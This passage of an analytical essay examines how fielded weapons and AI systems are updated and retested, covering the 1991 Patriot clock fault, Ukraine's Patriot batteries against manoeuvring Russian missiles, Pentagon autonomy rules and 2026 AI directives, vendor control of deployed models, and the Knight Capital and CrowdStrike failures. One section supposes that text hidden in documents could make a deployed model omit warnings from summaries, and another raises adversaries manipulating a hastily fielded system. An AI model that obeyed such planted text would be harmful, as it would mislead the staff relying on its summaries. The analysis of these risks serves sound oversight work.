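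The office confirmed the problem, wrote a correction and released it on 16 February. On 21 February it told Patriot users that "very long run times" could shift the range gate and that a software change was on its way. The new software reached Dhahran on 26 February. Officials attributed the delay to the difficulty of arranging air and ground transport in wartime.

The correction took five days to prepare and another ten to deliver. The earlier rule for weighing a test against delay would have helped little, because skipping every test could have saved only part of the first five days. To install the correction, a crew also had to shut its battery down for at least one or two hours. The office changed the Patriot's software six times during the conflict.

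The Seattle Times' *Patriot Missile's Tragic Failure Might Have Been Averted* (1991), which draws on army documents that the Associated Press obtained, gives a slightly different chronology. It reports that the new software arrived in Saudi Arabia on 24 February but nobody installed it at the battery until after the attack. The accounts could both be right if the tape spent two days travelling within the country. The newspaper also reports that the army sent no alert bulletins to crews, which is hard to reconcile with the message of 21 February. Neither account mentions anyone telling the crews to restart their computers.

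The army's investigators called the software fault the most likely explanation but said nobody would ever know the exact reason for certain. GAO, however, named the fault as the cause.

### What a restart would have done

A crew could have cleared the error without new software by restarting the system, which took 60 to 90 seconds and reset the clock to zero. Restarting every eight hours would have kept the shift to about 20% and taken the system offline for no more than four and a half minutes a day. A Scud might have arrived during a restart, but by GAO's figures, the battery at Dhahran had been unable to track any Scud for about the last 80 hours before the attack.

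A battery that had been running for 100 hours on 25 February must have last restarted on about 21 February, around the time the office sent its vague warning. If that message had told crews to restart every eight hours, the battery's crew would have had four days to act on it. Restarting would have worked however long the new software took to arrive.

The office gave no limit because its officials thought the Israeli experience was unusual and assumed that other crews were not running their systems for eight hours or more at a time. They also never used the Israeli data to work out when the system would stop tracking, though the calculation is short. A shift of 20% in eight hours is 2.5% an hour, which reaches 50% after 20 hours. According to the Seattle Times, technicians regarded the problem as minor compared with other improvements they were making.

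The officials could have checked their assumption by asking each battery how long it had been running. Without a number, each crew had to guess what "very long" meant. A crew that knew the system's original purpose might have restarted it after half a day, while a crew that had already run it for three days without noticing trouble could reasonably have kept going. Crews could have followed an order to restart every eight hours without understanding the fault.

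### Did an earlier correction cause the fault?

In *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile* (July 1992), the computer scientist Robert Skeel pointed out that the rounding error alone does not explain the failure. Tracking depends on the time between two radar pulses. If the computer converts both times with the same slightly wrong value of 0.1, almost all of the error cancels when it subtracts one from the other. For pulses one second apart, the remaining error is about a millionth of a second, during which a Scud moves about 2 mm.

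According to Skeel, programmers had added a more accurate time-conversion routine during the war to help the Patriot deal with fast missiles. It was needed in about half a dozen places, but the programmers did not insert it in all of them. The computer then subtracted a time converted the old way from a time converted the new way, so the errors no longer cancelled. After 100 hours, this made the calculated interval too long by the full 0.3433 seconds.

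The published figures support much of this account. Every clock error in GAO's table matches the error that truncating 0.1 would produce. The Israeli data also showed a sizeable shift after eight hours, which would not have happened if the errors had cancelled out. The computer must therefore have been comparing the inaccurate time with a more accurate one.

But the figures cannot show when this mismatch entered the program. GAO confirms that programmers changed the software repeatedly but doesn't mention the conversion routine, and Skeel cites only "further inquiries". *Disasters due to rounding error*, an online list, favors Skeel's account over GAO's but adds no evidence. The army's technicians had seen no related tracking problems before. This could be because a wartime change introduced the fault, or equally because nobody had run a Patriot for so long against such fast targets. Skeel's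 account is the best available explanation of why the errors did not cancel, but no independent source confirms its history of the code.

If Skeel is right, the fault was a negative flip, and correcting only some of the conversions did more harm than leaving them all slightly wrong. An hour-long regression test would probably have missed the fault, because the gate would have shifted by only 7 m. GAO reports that an endurance test eventually followed, to check whether long running times caused other problems.

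A correctly aimed range gate would have let the battery fire, but the interceptors might still have missed. Skeel mentions serious doubts about whether Patriots could hit Scuds at all, so it is uncertain how many of the 28 soldiers a restart would have saved.

### Ukraine: missiles that change course

Ukraine now depends on the Patriot against Russian ballistic missiles, mainly the ground-launched Iskander-M and the air-launched Kinzhal. The most capable version supplied to Ukraine fires PAC-3 interceptors, which must collide with the incoming warhead. Crews have minutes, and sometimes only seconds, to respond, according to the Associated Press article *Why Russia's ballistic missiles are increasingly getting through Ukrainian defenses* (2026).

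The Patriot's software predicts where the interceptor and its target will meet, so Russia benefits from making its missiles less predictable. *Russia modified its missiles to evade Ukrainian air defence* (Balachuk, 2025) summarises a Financial Times report that the missiles had begun to dive steeply or manoeuvre near the end of their flight. The missile researcher Fabian Hoffmann argues in *What Happened to Ukraine's Ballistic Missile Defense?* (Missile Matters) that Russia could make the dive steeper by changing only the missile's onboard software and its route-planning software. *Iskander*, an analysis by the London defence institute RUSI, gives better decoys as another possible explanation but found no firm evidence for them.

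The effect of the changes varied. NV's *Patriot remains effective against upgraded Russian missiles* (2025) reports that Ukraine's air force said in May 2025 that missiles were already manoeuvring, but that Patriot crews had recently shot down six out of nine. The Special Inspector General for Operation Atlantic Resolve (2025), who oversees American aid to Ukraine, reports that Ukraine shot down only one of seven ballistic missiles on 28 June and seven of 13 missiles on 9 July, and attributes Ukraine's difficulties to the missiles' new ability to change course.

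The most widely quoted figures come from the Financial Times, which reported that the interception rate fell from 37% in August 2025 to 6% in September. RUSI's counts suggest a smaller drop. Ukraine intercepted 20 of 128 missiles between January and the start of summer (16%), 67 of 179 from June to September (37%), and 14 of 78 in the first 24 days of October (18%). On these figures, the summer rate was unusually high and the October rate was close to the earlier level. Six engagements accounted for 52 of the summer's 67 interceptions, so a few successful nights can change the rate for a whole month.

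These rates also count missiles aimed at places that no Patriot was protecting. Hoffmann notes that a proper assessment would need the number of attempted interceptions, which Ukraine does not publish. Crews short of interceptors may fire one at each missile instead of two. If one interceptor succeeds 65% of the time, at least one of two independent attempts succeeds about 88% of the time, so switching from two to one could sharply lower the overall rate without any software change on either side. Hoffmann doubts that this explains the drop in September, because interceptors were already scarce in August.

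### The reply to Russia's changes

Ukraine has been giving American engineers the kind of data they lacked in 1991. In April 2025 its air force said it had given the United States information for upgrading the Patriot against Russia's modified missiles, according to Apostrophe's *The Armed Forces of Ukraine provided data to the US* (2025). Balachuk reports that officials told the Financial Times the resulting updates often lag behind Russia's changes to the missiles.

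In November 2025 Ukraine's defence attaché in Washington said that the manufacturers Raytheon and Lockheed Martin were working with Ukraine on the problem (Roaten, *Ukraine works with RTX, Lockheed to update Patriot air defences*). By July 2026 the Ukrainian reserve officer Anatolii Khrapchynskyi was describing many upgrades to the Patriot and a substantial modernisation of its PAC-3 MSE interceptor (interview with Kupnovytska, 2026, *Росія отримала сигнатури Patriot*). By then there were also reports that Russia was preparing another version of the Iskander.

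There seems to be no public list of the updates with dates or test results. The secrecy is understandable, since Russia would use the information, but outsiders therefore cannot measure the delay between a Russian change and the American response, or tell whether an update contributed to the better results of summer 2025.

New hardware will take longer. In October 2026 the US Army agreed to support Lockheed Martin's development of another interceptor, PAC-3 Edge, at a cost of $660 million, according to Militarnyi's *Hypersonic Missile Interceptors for Patriot* (2026).

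By autumn 2026, Ukraine's most pressing problem was a shortage of interceptors. Between September and late November, it shot down 26 of the estimated 331 ballistic and hypersonic missiles that Russia launched over 83 days, or about 8%, according to NV's *Ukraine intercepted only 8% of Russian ballistic missiles in recent months* (2026). President Volodymyr Zelenskyy said Ukraine was receiving only 12 Patriot interceptors a month. Russia was launching about 120 missiles a month, so without other stocks, Ukraine could have stopped at most about 10% of them even if every interceptor had hit. The 8% interception rate is therefore very weak evidence about the quality of the software.

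No interim measure as simple as the 1991 restart is publicly known, but crews have adapted in ways that need no new software. Ukrinform's *ЗСУ змінили тактику застосування Patriot* (2026) describes crews using interceptors more sparingly and sometimes moving a battery into position for an ambush, then withdrawing it.

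## The Pentagon: rules for retesting changed weapons, and orders to update faster

The US Department of Defense has had a policy on weapons that act with some independence since November 2012, when Deputy Secretary Ashton Carter issued Directive 3000.09 (Congressional Research Service, *Defense Primer*). The 2023 version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, has fairly detailed rules for retesting a weapon after someone changes it. In 2026 the department's leaders ordered it to adopt new AI models much faster, and President Donald Trump ordered a revision of the directive. Since September 2025 the department has also called itself the Department of War, and its newer documents use that name.

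### Which weapons the directive covers

The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Most of Ukraine's last-mile targeting would count as semi-autonomous, because the pilot picks the vehicle before the software takes over. A drone sent to attack any tank of a particular model would be autonomous, since a type of vehicle does not count as a specific group.

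Both kinds must go through testing, but only some autonomous weapons also need approval from the department's most senior officials. Exempt weapons include those that defend a base or a crewed vehicle against sudden attack while an operator supervises. A Patriot battery shooting down missiles over an air base would probably be exempt.

The directive applies only to weapons, so a language model that helps staff draw up a list of targets seems to fall outside it, although a mistake in the list could kill the same people as a mistake in a missile. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* discusses treating the kill chain, the sequence of steps from finding a target to attacking it, as a weapon system, and notes that this would require a new definition. Under such a definition, replacing the language model would count as changing a weapon.

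### Retesting after a change

Before a weapon enters service, testers must confirm that its algorithms can be "rapidly reprogrammed on new input data". If the weapon needs senior approval, they must also have shown that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. The department therefore treats quick correction as part of safety, though it sets no time limit. A test of reprogramming alone can miss much of the delay, because the correction must also be delivered. The Patriot correction of 1991 took five days to prepare and ten to deliver.

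The main rule covers changes made after initial operational testing, in which the department tries out a weapon under realistic conditions. Any such change must undergo "appropriate" testing, in effect a regression test, to make sure that critical safety features have not degraded. Engineers should use automated tools and simulation whenever feasible.

How much the test covers depends on what counts as a critical safety feature, which the directive does not define. On a narrow reading, the term means things like the abort command and the limits on where the weapon may operate. A retrained recognition network could leave these intact and still mistake more ambulances for army trucks. A broader reading would include the ability to tell targets from other objects. This better fits the directive's central aim of preventing attacks on people and things the commander did not intend to hit.

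Another rule deals with distribution shift by requiring the service that owns the weapon to monitor both the system and its surroundings for changes that call for more testing. New enemy camouflage could therefore require a retest even if nobody had changed the software. Ukraine's published procedure depends on whether a manufacturer has changed the declared performance, and it has no obvious equivalent to this rule.

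### Operating states and a retrained network

The directive also requires extra tests when an update creates or revises an operating state, which it defines as "a variable or vector reflecting the status of the system". Under the directive, changes to the state transition matrix, which describes which states the system can move between, may mean repeating operational tests on the whole system.

An imaginary gun that defends a base against drones has four states. In the table, 1 means the gun can go directly from the state on the left to the state at the top, or stay in the same state.

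| From | Standby | Search | Track | Fire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standby | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Search | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Track | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Fire | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

If an update lets the gun go from searching to firing without tracking the object first, the 0 at the end of the second row becomes a 1. That change is serious enough to justify testing the whole system again. If an update adds a fifth state, such as handing a target to another gun, the matrix gains nine entries and testers have to examine how the gun behaves in the new state. The scheme suits conventional control software because programmers write down the states and the permitted moves between them.

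It suits a neural network much less well. If engineers retrain the network that recognises drones, the gun still has to search and track before it fires, so every entry in the table stays the same. But the objects that move the gun from one state to the next may have changed, and the new version might track large birds. On this reading, retraining does not trigger the extra tests for new states, and only the general check on safety features applies.

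The definition is loose enough that one could also count a network's weights as part of the system's status, since they are a list of numbers, and treat every retraining as a new operating state. Testers would then have to examine every new version. But this reading gives them little help in deciding how much testing is enough, because a trivial retraining and a dangerous one can both change nearly all the weights.

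A more useful matrix would contain probabilities, measured separately for each kind of object. If the old version of the gun fired in 1 of every 1,000 encounters with a friendly drone and the new version fired in 5, the matrix would show the difference. Testers would need about 2,900 encounters with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. A simulator could run that many, but its results would be only as reliable as its images of friendly drones, and a test range could hardly fly that many for each update. The directive does not require this kind of measurement, though its preference for simulation would allow it.

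### When a change needs senior approval again

An autonomous weapon not covered by the exemptions needs approval from three officials before formal development and again before it enters service. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second most senior military officer, take part in both decisions. The third official is the under secretary for research in the first decision and the under secretary for acquisition in the second.

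A modified weapon must go through both reviews again if its algorithms, missions, operating environment, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from those of the approved version, and the difference takes it outside the scope of the earlier approval. Whether a retrained model needs new reviews therefore depends heavily on how broad that approval was. If the officials approved a drone for use against tanks with the camouflage known in 2024, a model retrained for a new kind of netting might need their approval again. If they approved it for use against tanks however concealed, the same approval could cover years of retraining. A broad approval allows fast updates, but the officials who grant it are accepting future versions before anyone has seen their test results.

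The directive gives no measure of what counts as a substantial difference. A working group can advise a military service on whether a system needs review. It is hard to judge how the officials apply the test, because the department has disclosed little about individual weapons and reviews, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

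In cases of urgent military need, any of the four officials can ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the senior reviews. The waiver leaves in place the duty to carry out a legal review of a modification and the separate rules on testing, so a team in a hurry must still check that its update has left the safety features intact. This division is sensible because three very senior officials may take weeks to agree, while an automated regression test can finish in hours.

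The waiver rule does not define urgent need, set an expiry date or require anyone to carry out the missed review later. Congress has since enacted a provision on notification of waivers under the directive, recorded in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*.

### New models within 30 days

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set a much faster pace in an AI strategy for the Department of War (2026), a memorandum issued on 9 January. He told the department's Chief Digital and AI Office to arrange with vendors to get the latest models to users within 30 days of public release. The department is to make the ability to do this a primary criterion when it buys models. Hegseth argued that the military could not work with models "months or years old".

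The order does not specify which tests a new model must pass during those 30 days. Replacing one commercial model with another changes all the weights, so the old model's test results are a poor guide to the new one. The vendor's results may also need correcting. OpenAI took nineteen days to revise the health scores it had published for GPT-6 Astra, and an evaluator who relied on the first scores would have had eleven of the 30 days left to reassess the model.

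For much of the department's work, this is a small worry. One of the strategy's projects, GenAI.mil, gives leading models to three million civilian and military staff. If a new version writes slightly worse summaries, people will notice and can go back to the old one, provided the department keeps it available. The 30-day deadline, which Hegseth set for models at every level of the military, is more questionable for systems that help plan attacks.

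The memorandum also calls for a "wartime approach to blockers". Its key sentence, about eliminating "blockers to data sharing", also lists security authorisations, "test and evaluation and certification", contracting, hiring and other policies that inhibit rapid fielding. The grammar leaves some doubt about whether Hegseth wanted to remove obstacles to testing or regarded testing as an obstacle. The words "other policies" favour the second reading, because they imply that the items before them also inhibit fielding.

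To deal with such blockers, the under secretary for research sets up a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive non-statutory requirements. Because Directive 3000.09 is department policy and not a statute, the board could in principle waive the testing rules that the directive's own emergency waiver leaves in place. The memorandum does not mention the directive, however, and the law requires some operational testing, which the board cannot waive. The under secretary who runs the board also sets standards for tests during development and helps decide whether autonomous weapons may enter development, so one official is responsible for both careful testing and removing delays.

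### Is slowness the greater risk?

Hegseth told the department to treat moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment". The memorandum does not define alignment, which in AI research usually means that a system pursues the aims its developers or users intend.

This judgement rests on the view that military AI is a race in which the side that learns faster gains a growing advantage. Hegseth wanted troops to try out new systems, report back within days and receive updates "faster than the enemy can adapt". Ukraine's experience supports part of this argument, since an outdated recognition model can be useless however well its makers tested it. Newer models may also be more reliable, so waiting could keep a worse one in use for longer. Mike Rounds, a Republican senator from South Dakota, made a similar argument about the rules themselves. He said in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's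 AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that an AI policy can be outdated within six months and that the military has to be able to respond to its adversaries' new capabilities.

In terms of the earlier inequality, Hegseth claims that the harm of waiting, h × t, is larger than the expected loss a test would prevent, q × c × L. That is often plausible for a translation tool. It is also plausible for a drone that enemy jamming has already made useless, as long as the update cannot make the drone attack the wrong people. But L ranges from a badly worded email to a strike on a school, so no single answer can be right for the whole department.

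Better figures would help in weighing the delay from testing against the problems it prevents. Officials must report each month on how quickly the priority projects deploy their systems, and they must measure how much people use the systems and how the systems affect missions. But the memorandum does not require a count of faults, rollbacks or negative flips, so the people running these projects will know exactly how many days a test delayed them and have much less idea of what it prevented.

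Senator Ruben Gallego (2026), a Democrat from Arizona, warned in a letter to Hegseth on 12 June that revising the directive rapidly could speed up fielding, compress testing or limit the ability of commanders and operators to exercise judgement over the use of force. He was concerned that this could result in attacks on American troops, allies or civilians in countries that host American forces.

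Gallego then argued that such accidents could weaken the country's ability to fight. After a serious incident, a host country might withdraw permission for American forces to use its bases or fly over its territory. An adversary would therefore have a reason to cause such an incident by manipulating a system the Pentagon had fielded too quickly. This is a good argument because it answers the case for speed on military grounds. It also means testers cannot estimate the chance of a bad update from ordinary use alone.

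In the letter, Gallego asked how the department was balancing rapid adoption against this kind of manipulation, and requested answers by 26 June. Gallego had received none when NOTUS interviewed the senator the following week. Gallego said in the interview that taking people out of the decision to kill makes killing easier, and so makes it easier to go to war, an objection that would remain even if every update worked perfectly.

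The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and engage targets without further human action. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", which commanders can exercise when they decide where and when to switch the weapon on. A Pentagon official told NOTUS that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous functions, but that is not quite what the directive requires.

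### The order to rewrite the directive

On 5 June 2026 Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which replaced a Biden administration memorandum on AI and national security. It gave Hegseth 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered a review every year after that. CSIS notes that the directive had never had a fixed revision schedule. A yearly review is still slow compared with a 30-day target for new models, and vendors could release several generations of models between reviews.

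Readers of NSPM-11 disagree about how much it changes. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes a decisive shift in priority from cautious governance to speed. In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Vinh Nguyen and Michael Horowitz are less sure of that. Nguyen, formerly the chief responsible AI officer of the National Security Agency (NSA), sees speed and safeguards as joint requirements. Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 directive at the Pentagon, finds more continuity than change, but doubts whether people will trust this administration to carry out the safeguards.

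The text supports both views. It requires agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment, but also to test rigorously and ensure that AI systems are reliable, robust and controllable. Its definition of robustness is fairly demanding because it includes maintaining performance "outside intended operating conditions". The deadlines are less reassuring, because Hegseth's department had to finish its new rules on autonomous weapons a month before standard test methods were due. The NSA and the Director of National Intelligence had 120 days to submit those methods, including ways to keep systems reliable in service.

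The department does not appear to have published a revised directive by early December 2026, three months after the deadline, though it may have completed one without releasing it. For now, the 2023 version is the only public guide to what must happen after a modification.

Horowitz thought a new version made sense given the pace of the technology, and that clearer language would help the public understand a document written for officials. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating the definitions rather than replacing them. For systems that learn, the definitions of the operating state and the state transition matrix most need attention.

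The department is also reorganising the people who would use such weapons. On 30 September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one headquarters. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that its first working capability is due by 1 October 2027. The team setting it up plans to ask Congress for equipment-buying powers similar to those of a military service. According to the team's memorandum, Hegseth can delegate existing powers instead if Congress does not pass the legislation. The timetable Vincent describes includes no date for a new version of Directive 3000.09.

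### Testing as a continuous activity

The department did publish new rules for software in general. The Department of War's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), an instruction that took effect on 8 September, covers everything from office programs to software embedded in weapons, except early research. It tells developers to treat software as never finished and testing as continuous, not a "final gate". Automated tests should run with every code change, and staff at the lowest practical level should make decisions.

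This approach could make retesting both faster and more thorough. If the tests run automatically, engineers have less reason to skip them in an emergency. The instruction also requires that software be able to roll back or recover from a failure, and independent government testers must still run periodic security tests. But like any regression test, automated tests can miss a new problem, such as a decoy that nobody has photographed yet.

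Some provisions deal with AI directly. Before deploying a system that uses AI, a military service or agency must set measurable performance benchmarks and check that the system meets them. It must then keep monitoring those benchmarks while the system is in use, which might reveal distribution shift as well as a bad update. The instruction does not state whether a retrained model counts as a new deployment and so must meet the benchmarks before release. If not, a faulty version could reach users before monitoring revealed the problem.

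When AI tools write code for a safety-critical function, a person must review and approve the change. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) notes that developers remain accountable for such code. Review works reasonably well for ordinary programs because an engineer can read the changed lines. It would not work the same way for a retrained network, where the change is new values for perhaps millions of weights. A reviewer can approve the training data and test results but cannot tell from the weights what the new version will do.

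Developers must also record the models, versions and important datasets they use to generate or test software. These records are a step towards Srivastava's proposal to tie each test result to an exact configuration.

The department wants programmes to buy software through its software acquisition pathway, which it designed for frequent releases. It is still unclear whether the pathway is fast enough for AI. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (Lugo and Davis, 2026) tests it against a series of scenarios because AI systems depend on data and models that keep changing.

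### The test office and Congress

Several of the directive's retesting rules depend on the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office judges whether weapons work in realistic conditions. The office sets the standards for testing changes, and it directs both the extra tests for new operating states and the collection of data from weapons already in service. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's budget request for fiscal 2027 would cut the office's funding by two-thirds.

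The cut would come as the number of updates is supposed to rise. Automation could make up for some of the lost staff. Under the September instruction, operational testers are to accept automated results as evidence when these are realistic enough, but someone still has to decide whether they are. If the office is too small to do so for every update, the extra tests that the directive requires "as directed" might not be ordered.

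The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the annual defence bill, finished on 10 June 2026, would write the directive's review process into law, along with criteria for testing. It would make the test office responsible for ensuring that the weapons work as expected against enemies who adapt. Systems would need a way for operators to stop them and a record of how they selected their targets.

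If Congress wrote the retesting rules into law, Hegseth's board could no longer waive them to speed up an update, because it can waive only requirements that are not in statute. But a statute is harder to correct. If Congress copied the directive's language on operating states, for instance, testers could be left with a rule that fits neural networks badly and that the Pentagon could not revise by itself. A law that required a retest after each change but left the method to the department would avoid much of this problem.

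The Senate draft would also create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. It could supply some of the figures missing from the January strategy. The repository would be most useful if each entry recorded the software version, because investigators could then see whether a fault appeared with a particular update. According to NOTUS, the bill would also require the Pentagon to report incidents to Congress and share details of its safety testing.

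The House committee's less detailed version tells the Pentagon to consider many of the same issues when updating its policy, but leaves the department more freedom over the result. Liang thought it uncertain whether the Senate rules would pass Congress, although the committee's Republican majority had accepted them into the draft. Horowitz told NOTUS that the possible changes to the directive were not a great worry because the military has its own reasons to want reliable weapons. Horowitz nevertheless favoured a law making people central to decisions about the use of force.

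### Who may change a fielded model

When the services and commanders use a commercial model, the company that built it may still be able to change it. How easily it can do so depends on where the model runs. If the model runs on the company's own computers, the company can reword the system prompt, tighten a filter or withdraw the model in minutes. If the government holds the weights on its own network, the company has to deliver a new version and someone in government has to install it.

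This question became urgent during the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. Nguyen explains that the company refused to drop two contract limits, which barred the use of its Claude model in lethal autonomous weapons and in mass surveillance within the United States. The Pentagon wanted permission to use the model for all lawful purposes. It designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk and turned to other vendors, and the two sides went to court. Liang dates the government's measures to February and March 2026 and calls them unprecedented.

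Nguyen separates two issues in the dispute, who controls a system once the military is using it and what the military may lawfully do with it. A contract can limit how a customer uses a model without giving the vendor any technical means of switching it off. A vendor with no objection to any military use could still disrupt a mission through a careless update. A government that wants to protect its operations has reason to worry about careless updates as well as contractual limits.

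NSPM-11 requires agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company or adversary can prevent the use of an AI system that troops depend on, disable or degrade it, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. The rule covers what a company can do, so a promise not to interfere may not be enough. Keeping the weights on a government network would satisfy the rule better, and would also preserve the old version for a rollback if the vendor stopped offering it.

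The sentence is ambiguous in a way that matters in an emergency. If the words about knowledge and approval apply only to modifying the system, a vendor must have no means of disabling it. If they apply to the whole list, a vendor could keep an emergency switch and use it with permission. Nguyen reads the sentence the second way.

On 13 June, eight days after Trump signed the memorandum, *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that Anthropic would disable two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all customers. The government had imposed export controls on them, citing national security. Anthropic was responding to a government order, so this was hardly the kind of interference that NSPM-11 aims to prevent, but a customer in the middle of a task loses the model whoever made the decision.

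An urgent safety fix is a harder case. Suppose a vendor discovers on a Saturday that text hidden in ordinary documents can make a deployed model omit warnings from its summaries. The vendor could reword the system prompt or return to an older version, but either might count as a material modification. It could tighten a filter, but if the filter also blocked harmless requests, an agency might say the vendor had degraded the system, and switching the model off would certainly count as disabling it.

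NSPM-11 has no explicit exception for such a fix. It does not define a material change, name an official who can approve one quickly, or set a time limit for the decision. The model could keep producing faulty summaries while the vendor looked for someone with the authority to approve the fix.

Requiring approval still makes sense, because a vendor does not know what its military customers are doing at a given moment, and a fix that helps most users could break something during an operation. This happened to Ukrainian drone crews in October 2026, when SpaceX changed Starlink's speed limits without warning. But a vendor with many customers may notice a fault long before any one agency does, so the decision should be quick, though the vendor should not make it alone.

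The memorandum directs agencies to end contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" contrary to its policies, and one emergency patch made without permission would not be a pattern. Agency heads can grant exceptions of up to a year, and must report each one to two of the president's advisers within 30 days. These exceptions let an agency keep doing business with a company, but do not authorise a particular patch. After the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic, a cautious company might prefer to wait for written permission even when users are at risk.

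Agencies could solve much of this in their contracts, because NSPM-11 does not prevent them from approving changes in advance. A contract could let the vendor return to any version the government had already tested, or block a specific attack for 24 hours, provided it told a named duty officer at once. Larger changes would still need a case-by-case decision. Approval does not show that a patch works, so if the model were part of a weapon, the directive's tests would also apply.

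A vendor waiting for permission can still warn its users. It could describe the fault and tell staff to check the original documents for missing warnings. This would not change the model, so the clause would not apply. The Patriot office had the same option in February 1991.

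## Knight Capital, CrowdStrike and Cloudflare: fast updates that failed at scale

A vendor that has to wait for permission may leave a fault in place too long. But when a company can change all its customers' systems at once, a bad update can reach everyone before the first complaint arrives. The stockbroker Knight Capital had a large failure after a fast update in 2012, as did the security company CrowdStrike in 2024 and the internet company Cloudflare in 2025.

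Of these failures, only Cloudflare's November 2025 outage involved a machine-learning model, and the model's weights were not at fault. But the CrowdStrike and Cloudflare failures both came from data files and settings, which the companies released with fewer precautions than program code. AI systems also depend on such files and settings.

### Knight Capital: one server out of eight

Knight accounted for about 10% of trading in US-listed shares. Its order router, SMARS, took a customer's order and sent smaller orders to the exchanges until it had bought or sold the full amount. The fullest account of the failure is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US share trading. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

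On 3 July 2012 the SEC approved a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders, to start on 1 August. Knight wrote new code for SMARS so its customers could take part from the first day. Its programmers marked the orders that should use this code by reusing a flag, a yes-or-no setting that had once switched on a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on the servers. Reusing the flag was safe only if the new code replaced Power Peg on every server.

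Power Peg originally counted the shares it had traded and stopped when it had filled the customer's order. In 2005 programmers moved the counting function to another part of SMARS and did not retest Power Peg. After that change, it would have kept sending orders without limit if anyone had run it. The fault went unnoticed for seven years because Power Peg was not in use.

From 27 July a technician copied the new code to a few servers at a time over several days, but missed one of the eight. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check the work. Installing the code gradually gave Knight little of the protection of a staged rollout, because the exchange's programme had not started and the new code had no live orders to handle.

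The first signs of trouble came at 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, when Knight received orders for pre-market trading and one of its systems began sending staff emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of them before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them as they arrived.

When the market opened, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag switched on Power Peg. Over about 45 minutes, SMARS turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. Other investors suffered too, as the price of 37 of the stocks moved by more than 10% while Knight was doing over half of the trading.

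Knight lost more than $460 million on these positions, or about $10 million per minute of trading. The losses nearly bankrupted the firm, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013). A group of investors rescued it, and it later merged with its rival Getco, as Finextra's *Knight Capital reaches $12m SEC settlement over IT meltdown* reports.

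### A rollback that spread the fault

Senior staff saw the unwanted shares piling up soon after the market opened. The account holding them had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop orders. The monitoring screen did not show the limit and lagged during heavy trading. Knight also had no instructions on when to disconnect a faulty system, so its technicians looked for the cause while SMARS kept trading.

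In one attempt to fix the problem, Knight removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. This ordinary rollback made things worse, because orders were still arriving with the flag set to yes and those seven servers now ran Power Peg too. If SMARS shared orders evenly among its servers, the rollback raised the proportion of these orders going wrong from one in eight to all of them. The SEC does not say when the rollback happened, so it is unclear how much of the loss it caused.

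The technicians had restored the old code but not the old inputs. Before the new programme, the old code was harmless because no order carried the flag that activated Power Peg, so they also had to stop setting that flag. An operator of an AI system can cause the same problem by restoring last month's weights but keeping this month's system prompt, since nobody may have tested the two together.

Disconnecting SMARS would have stopped the losses even if no one had found the fault, much as restarting the Patriot would have cleared its clock error. Disconnecting SMARS would also have interrupted legitimate trading, so the SEC wanted Knight's technicians to have clear guidance in advance on when to do it.

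The SEC thought a simple double-check of the servers could have prevented the incident. Under the earlier inequality, the check was worth making even if the chance of an error was very small. No fault was hurting customers in the days before 1 August, so the harm per hour of waiting, h, was close to zero. Knight had a deadline, but missing it would have meant joining the exchange's programme late.

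### CrowdStrike: 21 fields and 20 values

CrowdStrike's Falcon sensor is a program that watches for attacks on customers' computers. The company updates it in two ways. One is a sensor release, which contains program code and AI models. CrowdStrike tests each release, installs it on its own machines, gives it to early adopters and then offers it to everyone. Customers can choose to stay one or two versions behind.

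CrowdStrike's Rapid Response Content consists of data files that specify which patterns of behaviour an installed sensor should look for. The company describes these patterns as separate from its AI models. According to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the files were configuration data, not code, and were used to respond to new threats "at operational speed". Before July 2024, CrowdStrike sent them out after an automatic check, without releasing them in stages or letting customers delay them.

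The fault entered the sensor in a February 2024 release. The release added a way to detect attacks that misuse named pipes, which Windows programs use to pass data to one another. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that the new feature's definition listed 21 fields, but the code supplied values for only 20. A data file could give a pattern for each field or use a wildcard, which matches anything. As long as the 21st field held a wildcard, the sensor did not look for the missing value.

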